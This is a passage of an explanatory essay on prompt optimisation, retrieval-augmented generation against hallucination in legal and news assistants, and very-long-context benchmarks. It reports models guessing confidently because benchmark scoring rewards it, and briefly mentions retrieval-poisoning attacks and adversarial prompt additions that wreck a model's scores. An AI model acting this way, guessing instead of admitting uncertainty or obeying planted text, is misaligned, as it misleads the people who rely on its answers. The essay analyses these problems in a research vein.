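A held-out test exposes the mistake. On 1,000 new questions, the winning prompt's expected score is 70 again, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The new score is unbiased because those questions played no part in choosing the prompt. If someone tries several winners on the test questions and reports the highest score, that score is biased upward again.

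Using more questions during the search also reduces the false gain. With 1,000 questions per prompt, the best of the 50 would score about 73. The false gain also tends to be smaller when every prompt is tested on the same questions, since the model will get many of the same ones right whatever the wording. But then an easy set of questions raises all the scores, and comparing the prompts can't reveal that.

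Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's scores during the search were often 5 to 20 points higher than on the test. Their main result, an 8.4-point gain on GSM8K, is still real, because the test has 1,319 questions and the standard deviation of a score on it is about 1.1 points. They chose which instruction to report by its test score, which probably inflates the gain slightly.

Chen's runs include a much worse case on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. A search with GPT-4.1 mini found a prompt that scored 96.7 percent on the validation questions but 51.5 percent on the test. The original prompt scored 48.1 percent, so the gain was about 3 points rather than the nearly 50 that validation had suggested. Chen blames the selection of lucky scores, but luck alone could hardly explain a 45-point gap between validation and test, even with the 15 to 50 validation questions used in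 these runs. The validation questions were probably easier too. On a set of competition maths problems, Chen used the first 15 questions in the file for validation. The winning prompt scored 73.3 percent on those questions but 46.0 percent on the test, slightly below the original prompt. When Chen drew 15 questions at random instead, the winning prompt scored 55.3 percent on the test.

### What is left to gain on newer models

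Models now get far more training in following instructions, and this seems to have removed much of the gain from prompt search. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that, within several model families, larger models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, and almost all the versions trained on instructions or dialogue were less sensitive than the versions without that training. A 2023 result hinted at this. OPRO's best phrase beat "Let's think step by step" by 8 points on PaLM 2-L, but by only 4 on text-bison, a related model that had instruction training.

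Bad prompts can still make current models fail. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmful additions, and cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths from 76 to 10 percent. The additions were remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most answers then ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that sensitivity also persists in other forms, such as reactions to the requested output format or the available tools. Even so, these models may gain little from better prompts.

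*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku, running each combination three times. Of the 72 runs, 49 percent scored lower than the plain prompt. On one task, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task succeeded, about 65 percent of the runs on the other three made things worse. This suggests that the choice of task matters more than the choice of optimiser.

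In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found no significant gain from four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. Most of their tests had only 20 questions and very small searches, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. Their result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is more convincing because it used 190 test questions. On that set, GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting any new prompt. Their explanation is that rewording can correct a misunderstanding about the task or the format, but can't supply facts the model lacks or room for a longer answer.

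They also report an exception on gpt-6. GEPA raised its score on a financial analysis task from 70 to 89, although Yang and Li put the gain at 14 points rather than 19. They attribute about a quarter of those 14 points to scoring rules that GEPA inferred from its failures and wrote into the prompt. The rest seems to be a real improvement in the instructions.

Other recent results are better for the optimisers. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on chess puzzles with eight current models. GEPA had the highest median gain and improved six of the eight models, though the weakest stayed far behind. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checking, GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions not used in the search, but did not bring this small model up to the level of the best ones. A person may do better than an optimiser when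 labelled examples are scarce. *MAGE* (2026) found that, with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every reflective optimiser it tested.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt may work on one model because of that model's quirks. APE's best phrase for InstructGPT was an instruction to work things out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". On GSM8K, it scored about 2 points higher than "Let's think step by step" with InstructGPT, but 13 points lower with PaLM 2-L.

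GEPA's prompts have transferred better between models. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B and then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The average gain was 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini. These prompts are long explanations of the task, and a clear explanation ought to help more than one model.

Prompts made for one model have had mixed results on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts made for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that had consistently helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt. Anyone who changes models therefore has to test the prompt again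 and perhaps repeat the search, so the gains don't build up from one model to the next as gains from better training methods can.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The best argument for prompt search is Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of GEPA, a prompt search method, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. On Qwen3 8B, GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task and raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.9 percent. GEPA reached 54.9 percent with about a sixth as many rollouts. It scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with its largest lead, 19 points, on HotpotQA, where the system has to search for documents twice. The exception was competition maths, where GRPO scored 38 percent and GEPA 32 percent.

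GEPA has an obvious advantage because it can read why an attempt failed, whereas GRPO receives only a number. But the comparison favors GEPA more than it may seem to. As Agrawal and colleagues note, recent GRPO projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is a fairly short run. The starting prompts were also minimal. For the second search on HotpotQA, the model was told only to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's prompt instructs it to look for what the first search missed. A competent engineer might have written much the same after reading a few failures, but the comparison doesn't include a hand-written prompt of this kind.

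Chen tested another simple alternative, which shows a model some random examples, asks it for a prompt and keeps the prompt that scores best, much like APE in 2022. With GPT-4.1 mini on the same six tasks, this simple search and GEPA both averaged 61.1 percent, up from 50.2, but the simple search used 55 percent fewer rollouts. GEPA was better on HotpotQA and one of the maths tests, and the simple search was better on three other tasks. These were single runs, and Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on one task after it had done badly with a small one, so the exact tie means little. Still, the gain of about 11 points held up in an independent test, and most of it did not require GEPA's more elaborate method. Simple retrying had done similarly well against LATS and Reflexion.

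GEPA looks stronger where a program can give detailed feedback. Agrawal and colleagues used it to write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip. A GPT-4o agent with up to ten attempts and the compiler's error messages wrote code that used 4 percent of the chip's vector capacity on average. With a single prompt from GEPA, the same agent reached 27 percent. The search could draw on relevant pages of the technical manual, so the prompt probably supplied knowledge that GPT-4o lacked.

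Better prompts can't fix every multi-step system, however. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAPO* that failures often come from how the steps interact, so a search limited to prompts can miss the bottleneck.

### A narrower use

Prompt search has fallen short of the expectation that its gains would grow as models improved. Better models write better candidate prompts but also need them less, and on ordinary question-answering the second effect seems to have been at least as strong so far. The exception on gpt-6 suggests that this pattern may not always hold.

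The method is still useful, but now as a way to tune a particular system for a particular job. It suits a company that runs the same task thousands of times on a cheap model and can score the results automatically. Developers can also use it on commercial models whose weights they can't change. In Chen's runs, a search cost roughly $8 to $11 per task, including the final test, so a failed search wastes little money. Skipping the test is riskier, because about half of the searches on Claude Haiku produced a prompt worse than the one they started with.

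## Retrieval as a cure for hallucination

Retrieval means looking up documents and adding passages from them to a model's input before it answers. Unlike rewording a prompt, this can supply facts that the model lacks. Developers hoped it would deal with hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Researchers said in 2020 and 2021 that retrieval made hallucinations rarer, and by 2023 some companies were selling products on the promise that it eliminated them.

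### Fewer errors or none

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its usual name, often shortened to RAG. A language model keeps what it has learned in its weights, where facts are hard to update or trace to a source. Lewis and his colleagues gave the model a collection of text to search as a second store of knowledge. The combined system set records on three question-answering tests and wrote more specific and factual text than a comparable model without search.

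A year later, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster et al., 2021) tested several versions of the method on chatbots that looked things up in Wikipedia. Chatbots without retrieval hallucinated regardless of their size or training data. Retrieval significantly reduced hallucination, including on subjects outside the training data, and the best systems could still hold a conversation.

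Companies selling legal research tools made lawyers a stronger promise. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, so there was an obvious market for a research assistant that never did this. On 25 October, LexisNexis (2023) launched Lexis+ AI with "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but further down in its press release it claimed only that the product "minimizes the risk" of invented content. Casetext, a legal software company, said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts", because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext and owns the legal database Westlaw, said in 2023 that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

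Dahn's full answer, which LawNext printed in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), was mostly about made-up cases and statutes. The LexisNexis slogan also covered only citations with links. Read narrowly, both companies were promising that the cited case would exist, but a busy lawyer could easily have thought they meant that the answer would be true.

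### From question to cited answer

A basic retrieval system works in six steps:

1. **Split.** Software cuts the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. **Embed.** A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that AutoGPT used for its memory. Mathematically, this is a vector *d*.
3. **Rank.** When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector *q* and ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it. A common measure is the cosine similarity, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
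4. **Insert.** The system puts the top few passages into the prompt along with the question.
5. **Generate.** The model writes an answer, usually under instructions to rely on the passages.
6. **Cite.** The model, or a separate program, attaches sources to the statements in the answer.

*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes the version that Shuster and colleagues used, which has one encoder for the conversation and another for the documents. Many systems use keyword search as well.

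Each of these steps can go wrong. Legal tools are good examples because they show users which documents the search returned. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compared those documents with the answers to work out where the errors came from.

Sometimes the right passage is missing. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searched only the company's own guides to legal practice, which often had no relevant passage for a question about case law. Splitting documents into passages can also lose information, for example by separating a rule from its exception.

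The search can also return a passage that only looks relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the words "judge" and "Luther" brought the vectors close together. When they asked it about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a definition of moral turpitude, a different legal concept.

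A relevant passage may be out of date. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Passages can also be false from the start, and on the open web someone may have planted them. *PoisonedRAG*, cited in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026), is about attacks that corrupt the documents a system searches.

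A model can ignore the right passage even when it is in the prompt. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that an old test for abortion laws still applied, and cited three articles that all discussed the end of that test, one with "Overturning of Roe" in its title. A model can also misread a passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to their creations in an online game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. In another answer, it made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, apparently inspired by a 1996 case.

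Citations don't always expose such errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag, which would mean it omitted the citations lawyers most needed.

### How small failures add up

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions, the model uses that passage faithfully 95 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the passages are sound. If these chances are independent and the model needs all three, the share of correct answers is

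0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83.

The system fails on 17 percent of questions, even though no single step looks bad. A perfect search would raise the share of correct answers only from 83 to 92 percent.

The number of false answers also depends on what the model does when the search finds nothing. If it always says so, it declines 10 percent of questions and answers about 7 percent falsely. If it guesses instead, up to 17 percent of its answers are false, or fewer if it gets some right from memory. A real system probably falls in between, because a model doesn't always detect that it has the wrong passage.

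### Testing the legal tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without search. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't afterward select the ones that produced embarrassing answers. The set included 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

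People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. An answer was accurate if it was correct and had valid references, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main points. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, graded 48 of the answers again and agreed on 85 percent of them.

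| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less often, but the last column shows that Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly by not answering. When it gave a complete answer, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4.

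The comparison with GPT-4 may also overstate the benefit of retrieval. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but it probably also encouraged GPT-4 to guess. Lexis+ AI's 26-point lead is too large to be due to chance. Westlaw's 10-point lead is much less certain because its standard error is about 5 points.

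Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more than Lexis+ AI partly because it wrote more. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If every hundred words carried the same risk, the 21 percent hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI would rise to about 31 percent at Westlaw's length. That increase would account for a little under half of the gap between them. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers of the three.

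The tools also failed at different steps. Poor search contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20 and 61 percent. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful passages but produced wrong conclusions from them.

### The vendors' replies

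Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, released in May 2024, because the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool. The objection to the comparison was fair, but the company had turned down three requests for access to the main tool. After it granted access, LawNext reported in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) that the main tool was accurate less often than Lexis+ AI and hallucinated nearly twice as often.

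Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90 percent accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. Magesh and colleagues say their questions were deliberately challenging and their rates are not estimates for everyday use, so both sets of results could be right. But even at 90 percent accuracy, one answer in ten is inaccurate, and Thomson Reuters had carried a warning about inaccuracies on the product's home page since its launch.

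LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination and that it had upgraded the product after the test. It also said that "linked" meant the user could open the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to the same famous case would also meet this definition. By August, Dahn was arguing in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that people should talk about "errors" instead of "hallucinations", since many take "hallucinations" to mean only fabrication. Neither company claimed that its answers were free of false statements.

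### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much broader test of assistants that can search the web. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries had professional journalists grade answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

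They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. This figure is often quoted as an error rate, but it includes serious sourcing problems, which affected 31 percent of answers. A better figure for false statements is the 20 percent of answers with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Assuming each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35 percent. Much of the difference therefore came from how a particular company had built its product, as with the legal tools.

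A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists the ways sourcing went wrong. Assistants produced links that did not exist, credited an outlet with a story it had only republished, and made inaccurate claims about which sources were available. Answers with these errors can look well supported until someone checks them. Few people may do so, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

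The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since the assistants compete with them for audiences. They also didn't test the same models with search switched off, so their study doesn't show how much searching helped. The EBU (2025) acknowledged some improvement over an earlier BBC study, although the two were not directly comparable. In July 2026 the EBU was still campaigning with the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then 10 percent of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news.

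### Why a model guesses

Retrieval can give a model the facts, but training also affects what the model does when retrieval doesn't find them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing.

Their argument starts with the main training run, in which a model learns to imitate text. They compare writing valid statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They show that if a model would sort a share *m* of statements wrongly, its error rate when writing is at least roughly 2*m*, minus some terms that are often small. Sorting doesn't work for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong right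 after this training, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Retrieval is a good remedy for this part of the problem because it puts the birthday into the prompt. Later training could also help by teaching the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the scoring of most tests discourages this. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is.

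Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs three points. Guessing is then worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would outweigh all the others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar case. It reports that even WildBench, a test that allows partial credit, is likely to give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

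Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search. It fits the example above, in which a willingness to abstain could cut false answers from 17 to 7 percent. It explains less about a model that has the right passage and misreads it. When Westlaw's tool confused a defendant with a court, there may have been little sign of uncertainty, so a penalty for wrong answers might not have prevented the error. Abstaining also makes a tool less useful. Ask Practical Law AI kept its hallucination rate down to 17 percent, but left lawyers without a complete answer to 62 percent of their questions.

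### Searches directed by the model

The basic pipeline searches once, using the question as the user wrote it. Newer systems leave more of the decisions to the model. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes a model that produces special tokens to mark whether retrieval would help, then evaluates its own output to choose the best version. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* cites several other designs, including adaptive retrieval, which adjusts the search to the complexity of the question, and corrective retrieval, which checks the passages before the model uses them.

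In agentic retrieval, the model can use search as a tool as many times as needed. It writes a query, reads the results and opens a promising page, then writes another query for what is still missing. It stops when it has enough to answer. OpenAI's Deep Research works this way. The design is close to AutoGPT's loop, but the job is narrower and the model is trained to do it.

Repeated searching mostly helps with missing and irrelevant passages. If further searches find half of what the first one missed, the 90 percent in the earlier calculation becomes 95 percent, and the share of correct answers rises from 83 to about 88 percent. The model may also detect a bad source by comparing it with others. But the system would need better sources or more careful reading to get beyond 92 percent.

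The two large studies don't measure the error rates of models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the legal tools date from spring 2024 and the broadcasters' results from 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the legal results to newer products, including a version of CoCounsel released in August 2025. Models have also improved without retrieval. On an earlier set of more than 800,000 legal questions, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 69 percent of the time and GPT-4 58 percent.

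A fall in errors since 2024 would therefore not be due only to search. The cleanest test would be to run one current model on the same questions with and without search, and count refusals separately from false answers. The closest comparison in the legal study is between GPT-4 without retrieval and Westlaw's retrieval tool, which appears to have been built on GPT-4. The hallucination rate was 43 percent for GPT-4 and 33 percent for Westlaw's tool.

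### What remains of the promise

Defenders of retrieval can reply that it became standard and cut errors substantially, so only the most ambitious claim failed. The evidence mostly supports them. Lewis and Shuster reported fewer false statements, and the later legal tools also hallucinated less than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did so about 60 percent less often, a large gain for any method that doesn't change the model's weights.

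Retrieval probably accounts for only part of that figure. LexisNexis said it also used a citation-checking service, ranked its content in other ways and tuned its models on hundreds of thousands of rated answers. Instructing GPT-4 not to hedge may also have widened the gap. Westlaw's smaller reduction of about 23 percent is closer to a like-for-like comparison, though that tool had extra checks too.

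By the spring of 2024, retrieval had not cured hallucination, if a cure means answers with no false statements. It came closer to fulfilling the narrower promise that cited cases would exist. The errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail mostly involve real cases that the tools misinterpreted or misapplied. These errors are harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them.

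Such errors also still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a US appeals court considered briefs that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel. LLRX reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One case can't establish how often this happens. Better checking by the lawyer would have caught the errors, and the court faulted him for leaving this to his staff. But a real cure for hallucination would have left much less to check.

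## Very long context as a substitute for memory

A longer context window can also supply facts that a model lacks. A developer puts the whole archive in the prompt, which avoids a search that might miss the right passage. GPT-4's standard window held 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words. Leading models now accept a million tokens, enough for eight or nine novels.

### Expectations from 2023 to 2025

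In May 2023 Anthropic extended Claude's context window from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. It suggested that customers put several documents or a whole book in the prompt, and thought this would probably work much better than embedding-based search for complex questions.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, with a window of up to a million tokens. In one demonstration, the model translated Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book in its prompt. If that worked, long prompts might replace some training as well as retrieval. Aschenbrenner's idea of "onboarding" a model followed in June. That month, researchers at Google DeepMind published LOFT, a benchmark to test whether long-context models could replace retrieval systems and databases. In *Long context*, an undated guide for developers, Google Cloud advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)".

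In July 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Big Technology that models learn within their context window, and that he saw no reason a window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime.

People hoped very long context would handle tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Given a company's email archive, a model might have to find the message that gives a delivery date, work out from forty messages why a project ran late, or learn how the company likes its reports written and still apply that next month. The context window empties when the session ends, so the last task requires either loading the same text again or storing the lesson somewhere else.

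### How attention reads a long input

In each layer of a transformer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. All three are vectors. Roughly speaking, the query represents what a token needs from the rest of the text, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The model compares the query of token *i* with the keys of all the tokens up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights:

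*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The model averages the values using the weights, which add up to 1. Each layer has many "heads", which do this in parallel with different vectors.

An input of *n* tokens requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per attention head, or about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text 100 times as long therefore takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to length, so total computation rises less steeply than the number of comparisons until the input gets very long.

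The model also has to keep the keys and values of everything it has read. Take a model with 32 layers that stores eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, each consisting of 128 numbers of two bytes. This comes to

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 ≈ 131,000 bytes per token,

or 131 gigabytes for a million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has these dimensions, although its window stops at 128,000 tokens. Its weights take up only 16 gigabytes.

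Providers can save a text's keys and values and reuse them for later questions about it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, but $0.20 per million for tokens read from this cache. A thousand questions about the same million-token archive would cost about $8,000 without the cache and $208 with it, excluding output and any storage charge. Retrieving 5,000 uncached tokens for each question would still be cheaper, at $40 in total, but caching has made reading everything affordable for an archive that rarely changes.

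### Why a model may not use its whole window

A model may accept a million tokens without using them all well, and the formula for the weights suggests one reason. Suppose the one relevant token has an exponent 10 higher than all the others. Its weight is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n* − 1),

which is 69 percent with 10,000 tokens and 2 percent with a million. To keep its share when the input becomes 100 times longer, the relevant token's lead has to grow by ln(100), or about 4.6. A model can learn to make such sharp distinctions, so this is a difficulty rather than a hard limit.

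Passages that resemble the right one are worse than random text because they score highly too. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by adding passages to a prompt that already contained the one with the answer. Passages returned by a search for the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the prompt got longer.

Training data also rarely requires a model to use very long context. Few texts are a million tokens long, and fewer still contain a sentence that can't be understood without something half a million tokens earlier.

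*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models did worse on longer inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant text, and even when the rest of the input was blank space. The explanations above don't fully account for this result. Blank space contains nothing a model could mistake for the answer, so length itself seems to do some harm.

### From one sentence to scattered clues

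In the easiest test, known as needle in a haystack, the model must answer a question about a sentence hidden at different depths in a long document. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the sentence usually has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it easier to find. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do most real work with documents.

*Lost in the Middle*, by Liu and colleagues (2023), gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76 percent of questions correctly when the right document came first and 54 percent when it was in the middle, slightly below the 56 percent it got with no documents.

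RULER, which Nvidia researchers published in 2024, added harder tasks, such as finding several hidden items, following a chain of variables and counting the most frequent words. They set a pass mark of 85.6 percent, the score of an older model on short inputs. Only about half of the models they tested passed at 32,000 tokens, though every model had an advertised window of at least that length. A version of GPT-4 with a window of 128,000 tokens passed at 64,000 but not at 128,000.

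Many of these tasks still let a model find the answer by looking for words from the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, removes those shared words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a hidden sentence, that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and a question about which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make the connection while reading thousands of irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o's score on NoLiMa fell from 99.3 percent on short inputs to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens.

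Small models still do very poorly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 percent on it at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 percent over the same range. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how the model represents each token's position, raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1 percent. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes the test stricter by requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

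Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models became less reliable at many simple tasks as the input grew, even at copying out a string of repeated words. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it stands to gain if developers lose confidence in long prompts. But the paper's main finding agrees with the other tests and with what the models' own developers soon reported.

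### Frontier models in 2026

OpenAI's MRCR test hides several very similar items in a long conversation. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The model has to find all the tapir poems, track their order and reproduce the right one. The hardest version has eight such items.

In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* compared three models advertised as handling a million tokens. At that length, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3 percent in the same range, up from 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison noted that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting problem with long context. This model, at least, no longer loses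 text in the middle of a long input, and it now rarely confuses similar passages.

Combining facts is harder. GraphWalks fills the window with links between nodes that have random names. In the easier task, the model lists every node that links directly to a given one. In the harder task, it has to follow the links outwards and list every node a certain number of steps away. The score, called F1, falls both when the model leaves out a right answer and when it adds a wrong one. Anthropic published these results in June 2026:

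| Model | Direct links, 256K tokens | Direct links, 1M | Several steps, 256K | Several steps, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 almost never misses a direct link, even at a million tokens. On the harder task, its score drops 12 points when the input grows from 256,000 to a million tokens, while GPT-5.5's drops 28. These puzzles matter because lawyers and historians also have to follow connections through large archives. A short program could solve the puzzles perfectly, but no simple program can follow the connections in an archive.

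By September, Anthropic had replaced GraphWalks with ProgramBench, which is closer to real work. A model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write code that behaves the same way. Some attempts use the full million tokens. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.6 percent on the hidden tests and Fable 5 scores 86.3 percent. These scores don't isolate the effect of length, because the longest attempts probably also involve the hardest programs.

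Neither company's report includes NoLiMa, so it is less clear how well these models find a passage that shares no words with the question. Anthropic's methods suggest that a full window isn't always the best choice. In tests on difficult web searches, Anthropic had Mythos 5 summarise its work after 200,000 tokens, with 800,000 still free. On ProgramBench, a team of five agents with separate windows scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent, though the team used more tokens in total.

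### Learning Kalamang from a book

The language Kalamang was a good test of learning from a prompt because models had not seen it in training. Tanzer and colleagues built the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book around a 500-page Kalamang grammar with more than 1,000 translated examples. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

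In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) questioned the natural conclusion that Gemini had learned the grammar. They noted that each of the original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences. The person Google compared with the model was not fluent in Kalamang and had rated both the model's translations and their own.

They split the book into its examples and its explanations, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored 100 translations with chrF++, which measures how much the characters and words in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

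| Material in the prompt | Length (words and punctuation) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
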